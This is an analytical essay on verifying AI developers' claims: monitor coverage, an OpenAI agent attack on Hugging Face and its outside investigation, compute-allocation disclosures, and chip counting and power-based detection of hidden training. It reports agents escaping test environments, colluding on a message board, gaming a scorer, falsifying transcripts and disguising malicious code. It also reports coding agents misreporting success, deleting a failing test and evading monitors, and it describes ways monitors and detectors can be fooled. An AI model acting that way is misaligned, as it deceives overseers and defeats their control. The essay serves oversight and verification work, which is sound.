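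monika_j and Hobbhahn, who work on outside evaluation at Apollo Research, want developers to state claims about their monitors that an embedded evaluator can then test. One is that monitors cover every internal use of AI, and another is that they would detect a "rogue internal deployment", meaning an agent that runs inside the company outside its developer's control. They also want evidence that the monitors themselves can be trusted. A monitor built from the same model as the agents might share their blind spots or side with them. Anthropic uses weaker models as its offline monitors, which may reduce the second danger but makes it easier for a stronger agent to mislead them. Planted cases can measure whether a weak monitor misses too much, but they're less useful for finding out whether a monitor would knowingly let another AI off.

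Publishing a detailed breakdown of what monitors miss would help anyone trying to evade them, and future models may train on it. A developer could publish the overall detection rate and the false alarm rate, and share the breakdown only with evaluators and the government.

### Checking the other figures

To check coverage, a verifier can compare two sets of logs. The software that runs the agents records every action, and the monitor records every action it has examined. Any action that appears only in the software's logs went unmonitored. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's earlier monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. Diario TI reports their finding that about 10% of the traffic due for monitoring from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. A coverage figure based on what OpenAI intended to monitor could therefore have been about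 10 points too high, even if OpenAI had reported it in good faith.

Comparing logs won't reveal a platform that keeps no activity logs, or one that the developer left out of the total. A separate record of how much text the developer's models generated on its own computers could reveal such platforms. If the models generated 10 trillion tokens in a month and the monitored platforms account for 8 trillion, a fifth of the use happened elsewhere. Some of it may be harmless, such as writing practice questions for training, but the developer should have to say what it was.

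Timestamps show how long each review took. The verifier should report the slowest reviews as well as the typical one, and should separately time how soon the monitor raised an alarm, how soon a person read it, and how soon someone acted. At Anthropic, the online monitor takes seconds, but METR criticised how slow human review was. A tester can measure all three delays at once by planting a case and timing the response.

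Finally, people should read a random sample of transcripts that the monitor did not flag, which is a good way to catch a monitor that misses common problems. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research group Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them and evaded monitoring in a similar share. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then announced that it had converted the set of tests.

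That 2% is between 10 and 20 times the rate at which Anthropic's offline monitor flags cases. The models, tasks and definitions differ, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's monitor misses anything. But if 2% of its unflagged transcripts contained something serious, someone reading a sample of 300 would expect to find about six, so checking would take little work.

Reading transcripts at random is a poor way to find rare problems. A verifier who reads 3,000 unflagged transcripts and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident, by the sampling formula given earlier, that fewer than one in 1,000 is bad. But if agents produce 50 million such transcripts a week, almost 50,000 of them could still be bad. The verifier can do better by reading more of the transcripts in which agents had access to something valuable, such as passwords or the files that contain a model. Problems as rare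 as one in a million still require planted cases.

### What OpenAI's monitors saw before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their closed test environment. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the tests continued. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other companies' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud computing provider Modal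 Labs.

Two weeks therefore passed between the June alert and the peak of the attack. Judged on detection alone, the monitoring tool worked, but the response failed, so a verifier should measure the time from alert to action as well as the time to review.

Coverage also failed, because OpenAI had its weakest protection in place during some of its riskiest work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents were working under reduced safeguards. A company has a reason to relax its safeguards for a hacking test, since testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to.

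### What the outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited outsiders in while its own investigation was still going on. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company's premises between 29 July and 16 August. Two of the three work for METR and one for Redwood Research. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

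OpenAI gave the outside investigators the contents of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves or run the internal research model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had locked that model away.

The first batch of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, so it over-represented agents that joined the attack and could not be used to estimate what share of all agents did. After the investigators raised questions about the data, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board.

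The investigators then tested whether this set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had seen only a little over 90% of what the agents did there. Comparing the board with the transcripts was a much better check than relying on OpenAI's assurance that nothing was missing, although OpenAI had supplied both.

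They established the following:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.
- Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale.
- The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers mattered less.
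- Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its targets.
- Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

The large number of agents made the attack hard to investigate. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. These AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to accept the attackers' view of events. One reader failed to make clear that an agent had deliberately disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators saw no sign that the readers were lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

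The records were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A verifier who relies on logs has to consider that the agents, as well as the developer, may have altered them.

Much else was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI had limited the period covered to 26 June–13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into more of OpenAI's systems. The investigators did not assess the company's safeguards, its response or its plans to prevent another attack, and they did not look into how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI reported that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, but the investigators did not see its report before publication and did not check it.

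A full investigation would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They admit that this worry influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal right to investigate serious incidents would reduce this pressure.

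### Monitoring that depends on readable reasoning

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. By late October, it said it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment where a model can use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Diario TI describes four layers of monitoring: probes look for warning signs in the model's internal activity, a second model reads the conversation and the reasoning, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and, for sensitive work, OpenAI compares the results with network records.

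The response still has gaps. Outside frontier training, alerts reach the people responsible only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched those alerts off for internal Codex traffic. The real attack peaked over a weekend, and an alert sent at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. That is about twice as long as the warning the new monitors gave in OpenAI's replay of the attack.

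Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the poor work of the AI readers in the outside investigation casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to have models read other models' reasoning. The comparison is only partly fair, because reconstructing how hundreds of agents cooperated over several days is much harder than noticing that one of them is discussing stolen passwords. But a monitor that accepts an agent's excuses as readily as those readers did would miss misconduct that the agent makes sound reasonable.

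A more lasting problem is that the agents' reasoning may stop being informative. In July the agents wrote openly about cheating and seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, which is why investigators could learn so much from it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely on reading their models' reasoning and consider it fragile, according to Diario TI. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that make agents possible to monitor in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, and reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than expected.

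A detection rate measured on one model may therefore be too high for its successor, even if the monitor hasn't changed. The verifier would have to repeat the planted tests for each new model, and could run them both with and without the agent's reasoning visible to the monitor. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 40% without the reasoning, the developer would know how much oversight it would lose if the monitor could no longer rely on that reasoning.

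## Measuring where the computing power goes

Agents, experiments and training runs all need chips, so a record of how a developer used its chips is also a record of its research. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". The total is fairly easy to verify, because someone has to pay for the chips and the electricity. The amount used for safety research is much harder to verify, because the same chips do every kind of work and the developer labels the jobs.

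### What a developer does with its chips

| Use | What it includes | Where the boundary is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Running finished models for the people and companies that use them | The developer may later train on customers' conversations |
| Final training runs | Producing the version of a model that the developer releases | An abandoned run might count as an experiment |
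| Experiments | Trying out changes to the training method, and creating or filtering training data | Some experiments test safety methods |
| Agents doing research | Running the agents that write code and start experiments | An experiment that an agent starts could count here or in the row above |
| Safety work | Alignment, evaluation, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model | A method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful |

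The share of compute that a company attributes to its agents could depend heavily on whether it counts their experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that in 2027 the leading company will use only 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers, but 35% for their experiments. That company could truthfully say that its agents used no more than 10% of its compute, although they would be deciding how to use 40% or more.

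In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a log that would show where a company's computing power goes. For each research job, the company would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any agent that started it. They also count idle chips and safeguard classifiers, which are AI models that check for misuse. In their made-up public disclosure, 64% of computing power goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% to serving customers, 2% to serving customers in ways that feed back into training, 4% to safeguard classifiers and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle.

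### Operations, chip-hours or money

A team's measured share of computing power can change with the unit. Suppose a developer gives its safety team 1,000 chip-hours on old chips and its other researchers 1,000 chip-hours on new ones. A new chip performs four times as many operations per hour and costs twice as much to rent. The safety team's share is then 50% by chip-hours, 20% by operations and about 33% by rental cost.

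| Unit | Safety team | Other researchers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Money, in hours of old-chip rent | 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| Operations, in hours of old-chip work | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |

Differences this large are realistic because chips are changing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the number of TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing capacity doubled. Dean and Larsen propose converting every chip into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip, and having companies publish the conversion ratios.

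A single ratio for converting each chip to H100 equivalents may not be enough. Running agents depends heavily on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, as well as on its raw speed. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as usually measured grew 2.6-fold. A new chip might therefore count as two H100s for training and nearly four for running agents. A developer that could choose the ratio after seeing the result could make either use look smaller.

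### What outsiders can infer from spending

Outsiders have company-wide figures only for spending. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on running models, and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure was only part of the cost, which OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI used these reports to estimate that research and training together cost about $5 billion, which implies roughly $2 billion of research compute for 2024. By that estimate, research and training made up 74% of the total. The share would be 69% with the $1 billion from the accounts.

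Anthropic's figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The table's estimates of free use and research come from the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Free use of Claude accounts for the rest of Anthropic's compute.

| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share |
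|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion | At least 66% |

Both companies therefore seem to have spent more on research than on serving customers. But Anthropic's research figure also includes its staff's use of Claude for any purpose. The filing describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but doesn't state how the company divides the cost. Moving $500 million of shared costs from one category to the other would change the research share by more than 5 percentage points.

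The estimates for OpenAI become less certain after 2024. Epoch AI cites projected research spending of about $9 billion in 2025, and says OpenAI's commitment of about $50 billion for all compute in 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget. Together these figures would put research at a little over half of the 2025 budget, but one is a projection and the other is rounded. To estimate the cost of running OpenAI's models from August to December 2025, Epoch AI had to assume that this cost rose and fell with revenue, which would be wrong if, for example, free use grew faster than paid use.

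Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, data generation and other research. A limit on the size of final training runs would therefore leave about 90% of research compute unrestricted. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that researchers would then keep finding better methods, and that progress would jump when someone approved a large run.

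Anthropic has given some evidence that the size of a training run is a poor guide to how capable the resulting model is. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. Much of the research that produces better algorithms runs on the same chips as training, so total research compute is probably better to track than the largest run.

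### Anthropic's week in July

Spending figures don't show how much research is about safety. Anthropic has published an estimate for one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of all the compute Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the compute used for research that AI agents carried out.

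The 6% and 12% figures are shares of different totals, which several journalists missed. Ghaffary wrote that 6–12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", but the figures exclude compute used to serve customers, and the safety work includes alignment and interpretability. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) treats the 12% as the share of research compute used for AI-driven research. This is probably a mistake, since Reuters' report by Soni agrees with Infobae.

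If AI-driven research used a fraction *q* of all research compute, the safety share of the remaining research was

(6% − 12% × *q*) / (1 − *q*)

With *q* at 25%, this comes to 4%. It reaches zero when *q* is 50%, so AI-driven research can't have used more than about half of Anthropic's research compute that week. The gap between 6% and 12% could arise just because people start the largest training runs, which would then count in the denominator of the 6% figure but not the 12% figure. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that agents are more inclined toward safety work or that safety teams use them more.

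The figures also depend on how Anthropic classified each job. Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, and called the result conservative. A hypothetical developer with 100 units of compute shows how much such a rule matters. It uses 50 units for research, of which 3 are for safety and another 4 serve both purposes.

| What the developer counts | Calculation | Safety share |
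|---|---|---|
| Safety work, out of all compute | 3 of 100 | 3% |
| Safety work, out of research | 3 of 50 | 6% |
| The same, with dual-purpose work relabelled as safety | 7 of 50 | 14% |
| The same, with 4 units of safeguard classifiers moved from serving to research | 11 of 54 | 20% |

The company's work is the same in every row. Anthropic's rule is closer to the second row than the third, which is to Anthropic's credit. But someone still has to judge what counts as "equally", and a job rated 60% safety might have been counted entirely as safety. Dean and Larsen would be stricter and count any job that improved capabilities at all as capability work.

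The week may not have been typical either. A safety team that steadily uses 6 units would have a 6% share in a week when all research used 100 units, and a 10% share in a week when all research used 60. Large training runs start and stop, so a developer can report quite different shares by picking different weeks. A verifier could avoid this by asking for data from a whole quarter, or by choosing the weeks at random after they have passed.

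Research and internal use made up 66% of Anthropic's compute spending, and 6% of that is roughly 4% of the total, or about $360 million in half a year. This assumes that July was typical and that the 6% share would be the same if measured in money, which isn't stated in the reports.

Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training large frontier models, Infobae reports. Reading transcripts, designing tests and debating what a result means depend more on people's time than on chips. A developer could have a fifth of its researchers working on safety and still report that safety uses 6% of its compute. If developers published headcount alongside the compute share, readers could tell whether a low share reflects few safety researchers or experiments that need little compute.

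### OpenAI's 20%

An earlier promise shows what happens when nobody specifies the denominator or checks the result. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping AI systems much smarter than people under control. Its Superalignment team was to lead the work, but OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received close to the promised amount of compute, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

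Quartz reported that, according to one person, OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year for four years. The words "secured so far" make the difference even larger, because AI companies' compute grows so fast. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending triples each year. Suppose a company has secured 100 units when it makes such a promise, uses them in the first year, and then triples its compute every year.

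| Reading of the promise | Units owed over four years | Share of the 4,000 units used |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the compute secured at the start | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the compute used each year | 800 | 20% |

The second reading requires 40 times as much compute as the first. OpenAI later described the promise as one to AI safety in general, so other teams' work could count towards it. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1–2% of compute. That is far below 20%, but even 1% of a fast-growing total might have met the promise on its narrowest reading.

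The sources' accounts are good evidence that the team had far less computing power than it expected. They can't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because a company with four years to deliver can say in the first year that the rest is coming. If the promise had specified the total against which the team's share would be measured, set a yearly minimum and let an outsider read the logs, the public would have known within a year whether OpenAI was keeping its word. Instead, the public learned of the problem from unnamed people after the team had gone.

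### Checking the developer's own records

Anyone who publishes the share of computing power spent on an activity should also publish how they defined that activity. Westover and Sheffield offer a set of definitions in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (LessWrong, 2026). They accept that no definition will perfectly identify the work that ends up improving a model. They would rather wrongly count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, and they would ignore disputes about jobs that use very little compute. If experts still couldn't agree on what counts as safety work, they would consider dropping the exemption for it, which would make a limit easier to enforce but would also penalise safety research.

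A verifier can rerun the developer's job classifier on a random sample of the log and compare the labels with the developer's. Each job's chance of being selected should be proportional to the compute it used. If 100 of 10,000 jobs use 80% of the compute, a sample of 300 jobs drawn with equal chances will contain only about three of the large ones, and the verifier will spend nearly all its time on jobs that hardly affect the result. Dean and Larsen propose that companies use the same weighting to choose which projects to describe publicly. Every two weeks, a company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research.

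As with Claude's ratings of AI-led work, the classifier may be wrong, so experts should label the disputed jobs independently. They could read the code, look at the data and trace where the output went. If it went into the next model's training, it is hard to argue that the job had nothing to do with capabilities. Where the experts still disagree, the verifier can report a range. For the invented developer above, the safety share would be 6% if all 4 disputed units count as capability work and 14% if they all count as safety.

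The labels are of little use if the records leave out part of the compute. To check for gaps, a verifier can compare the invoices for chips with the logs of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to them. A developer that rents 10,000 chips for a 30-day month pays for 7.2 million chip-hours. If the scheduler's logs account for 6.5 million and another 400,000 were idle, 300,000 are unexplained. That is about 4% of the total, the same share as the rough estimate of what Anthropic gives to safety. The gap might be due to downtime, a faulty log or an experiment that somebody wanted to hide.

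For Anthropic, the verifier could start from the total in the company's share prospectus, which reports $8.95 billion spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A company that misstates such a number in a prospectus risks legal penalties. Dean and Larsen want companies to include the division of compute in their financial disclosures too, partly because chief executives and boards would then check it more carefully. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't yet contain that division.

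Lifland says a verifier has to establish both that the compute it can see was used as the developer says and that there isn't more compute elsewhere. Internal records can provide much of the evidence for how the visible compute was used, but they are weak evidence that no other compute exists, because a developer that rents chips through another company can leave the invoice and the log out of its records. Finding those chips requires physical evidence or records from cloud providers.

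Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method would work against a company determined to get round it. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6%, even under heavy pressure. If they mean 6% of all compute, that would be accurate enough to tell whether a company had cut its capability research from 66% to 20%, but not whether its safety work had risen from 4% to 6%.

### Whether a safety share is a useful target

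Suppose a government required the invented developer to double its safety share of research from 6% to 12%. The developer could move 3 units from capability research to safety. It could instead move about 3.4 units from customers to safety and leave capability research unchanged. Or it could relabel 3 units of dual-purpose work as safety. All three would raise the published share to 12%, but only the first would slow the development of more capable models, and relabeling would add no safety research.

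*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In the model, the better choice depends on how much customers would gain once the period of rapid progress was over. If they would gain a lot, delay does enough harm that the compute should come from customers alone. If they would gain less, it should come from both.

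In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers and using more of it for safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. Cutting capability research as well improves either result by at most one percentage point. This supports using more compute for safety early, but the numbers depend on how quickly compute produces useful safety knowledge, which is an assumption in the model. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work loses little, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. Work that serves both purposes is therefore a problem for the policy as well as for measuring how compute is used.

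A minimum share can also reward waste. A safety team would lower its company's score by finding a way to run its tests on half the chips, and raise it by running every test twice. The amount of compute can also change greatly while the share stays constant. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that of a year earlier, so a steady 6% would have meant almost four times as much spending on both safety and the rest of research.

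A cap on capability research avoids some of this, because the developer doesn't have to find a use for compute that safety researchers don't need. In Dean and Larsen's second example, capability research falls from 66% to 20% of compute, and most of the difference goes to customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway progress by a year, a delay they consider too short to solve the problem. IFP, a think tank in Washington, would shift compute only after automated research passes a threshold for severe risk. That would spare companies a cap they may not need, but it requires measuring the risk first. Under any of these rules, a developer would still want to call its capability research something else, so disputed jobs should count as capability research until the developer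 shows otherwise.

For safety work, it may be more informative to record how much compute the safety teams asked for, how much they got and how long they waited. The people who spoke to Fortune complained about these things, and a low share of compute means something different at a company that grants every request than at one that refuses most of them. Managers could discourage staff from asking, so a verifier would have to interview the researchers as well as count the requests.

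## Checking computing use without trusting the developer's records

A developer that secretly broke a limit on capability research would keep the work out of its logs, and a government that wanted its own companies to win might help hide it. So a verifier has to find out how many chips the developer controls and where they are, what kind of work they did, and whether the computation the developer declared is the one that ran. It needs good evidence on all three points, because it could account for every operation on 100,000 declared chips and still miss 5,000 more in an undeclared building.

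Those 5,000 chips would provide significant computing power. If they were H100s running at 40% of peak speed, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

### Counting the chips

Counting AI chips is plausible mainly because so few factories can make them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, put the number at fewer than two dozen worldwide. He proposed that an international body count the chips as they leave the factories, track them to their buyers and keep a directory of their owners. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips and check their serial numbers to confirm that the registered owners still had them.

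Under Shavit's plan, each chip would also save a trace of its work about once every ten days, so a single chip from a forbidden training run could expose the whole run. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations and a developer owns 100,000 H100s. If a run used twice the limit, the excess would take about 314 chips, or 0.3% of the total, a year to compute. About 95% of those chips would have saved a trace in any 30 days. By the formula used for finding false records, inspecting roughly 770 random chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching at least one of them. Shavit's figures for other cases show that larger runs are much easier to catch.

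| Operations in the forbidden run | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year, with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries' nuclear material is where they say it is. Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10²⁵ operations among ten million faster chips would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Chips are in one way easier to account for than uranium, because each chip has a serial number, while uranium often comes as powder or gas that inspectors have to weigh and sample.

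It is harder to verify how chips have been used than how centrifuges have been used. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, but enrichment changes the uranium in a way inspectors can measure. A chip that has trained a forbidden model is physically the same as one that has forecast the weather, so Shavit proposes that chips save traces of their use. A forbidden model is also harder to contain than bomb material, because anyone can copy it without leaving a sign.

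Inspectors also need to detect ever smaller amounts of computing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that once took 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations would take 1.6 × 10²⁴, and catching it among 100,000 chips would require nearly 5,000 inspections a year instead of 60.

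A directory of chips started today would miss those already sold. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. They are replying to people who think the gap hardly matters because new chips will soon provide most of the world's computing power. Their argument seems right for a limit on training runs, since 5,000 hidden chips can do the same work however many others exist.

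### Finding chips that nobody declared

Large data centres are hard to hide. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, a site with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts. It needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph both. Outside researchers already use such images, along with building permits, to estimate the capacity of the largest sites. But a site with 5,000 chips needs only about 7 megawatts and could be mistaken for an ordinary factory or a small commercial data centre. Satellite images also don't show whether a building full of computers contains AI chips.

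For developers that rent, cloud providers have better records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which a provider calculates each customer's use as

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A customer that rents 1,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs them at 40% for 30 days has used about 10²⁴ operations. If it rents 500 from each of two providers, each provider sees only half of that total. The proposal therefore calls for providers to share information, as American banks may do about suspected money laundering. Even then, the providers would have to recognise that two customers with different names were the same company.

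People are the other source of evidence, because a hidden site needs electricians, engineers and researchers, and any of them might talk. MIRI's draft agreement relies on interviews and whistleblower programmes as well as on intelligence agencies, power records and short-notice inspections. Whistleblowers can reveal secrets that no sensor was in place to detect, but a verifier can't count on one coming forward, and silence is weak evidence that there is nothing to report. As agents take over research from people, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

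### Telling training from serving

Many proposed rules restrict training but allow developers to keep serving customers, so a verifier needs to distinguish the two. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at full power, then draw less while they exchange results before the next step. This cycle repeats about once a second, producing a regular rise and fall in the site's power use and heavy traffic between chips. Serving lacks this regular pattern because customers' requests start and finish at different times, and it needs much less communication between chips.

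Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a test that follows this beat even when it speeds up or slows down. The test needs only a meter at the site's power supply, taking two readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated it. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the test still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small training experiments, this disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute to produce an equally good model. These results are promising, but no one has yet confirmed them with readings from a real data centre.

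Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's internal numbers. Deliberately disguising training made it harder to detect, in one case substantially, though an extra test for that update restored most of the lost detection. Every disguise also slowed training, by 28% to 69%.

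Chips already report their own power use, temperature and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these reports to recognise training with 98% accuracy, but only 43% to 87% against the hardest disguises. The method needs no new equipment, but the developer's software reads the data and could replace it with a recording of permitted work. It is therefore suitable only for a developer that the verifier already largely trusts.

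These classifiers all learn from examples of training, and a developer might invent a disguise that none of the examples cover. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded a chip doing only permitted work and built a detector that raises an alarm at anything else. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and flagged at least 99.9% of the samples of training under five kinds of disguise.

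The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was active for only half an hour of that time. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but at one every 8.8 hours per chip, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. The test used one chip and a very small model, whereas a real data centre runs many models under changing demand, and a verifier would have to record all of them.

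The weak point is the recording of permitted work, because if the developer secretly trains during it, the detector learns to accept training. In one test, adding 18 samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work completely hid the best-disguised run and raised no alarm. Verifiers therefore need to watch the recording being made and regularly test the detector with training they run themselves. These test runs should closely resemble permitted work, because the detector in that test, though compromised, still caught undisguised training.

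Even a good detector shows only that a chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation.

### How much work a power meter can miss

A power meter is much less useful for measuring the amount of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that one operation on an Nvidia A100 chip could use anywhere from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format. A developer can do its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. If declared work uses a fraction *h* of the chip's capacity, the hidden work, as a fraction of that capacity, can't exceed the smaller of these two limits:

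energy limit = *h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_hidden + *b*

time limit = (1 − *h*) × *γ*

Here *r*_high and *r*_low are the most and the least energy that a declared operation might use, and *r*_hidden is the least that a hidden one might use. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about idle power, and *γ* is how many times faster the hidden work can run. When the declared number format was known, the three energy values were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 trillionths of a joule, which made *b* about 0.26, and *γ* was 2. When *h* is 42%, both limits equal 1.16.

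In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work amounting to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work uses simpler arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since a real developer may not be able to make every choice in its own favour at once. But the researchers also constructed a schedule that could hide at least 41%, so a meter on its own provides little assurance about how much computing was done.

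### When research consists of running models

The distinction between training and serving matters less as agents take over research. An agent writing code for the next model generates text the same way as one writing code for a customer, so the chips draw power the same way. Reinforcement learning also makes training and serving harder to tell apart, because the developer spends part of the run having the model attempt tasks and part updating it, and chips that only produce the attempts appear to be serving.

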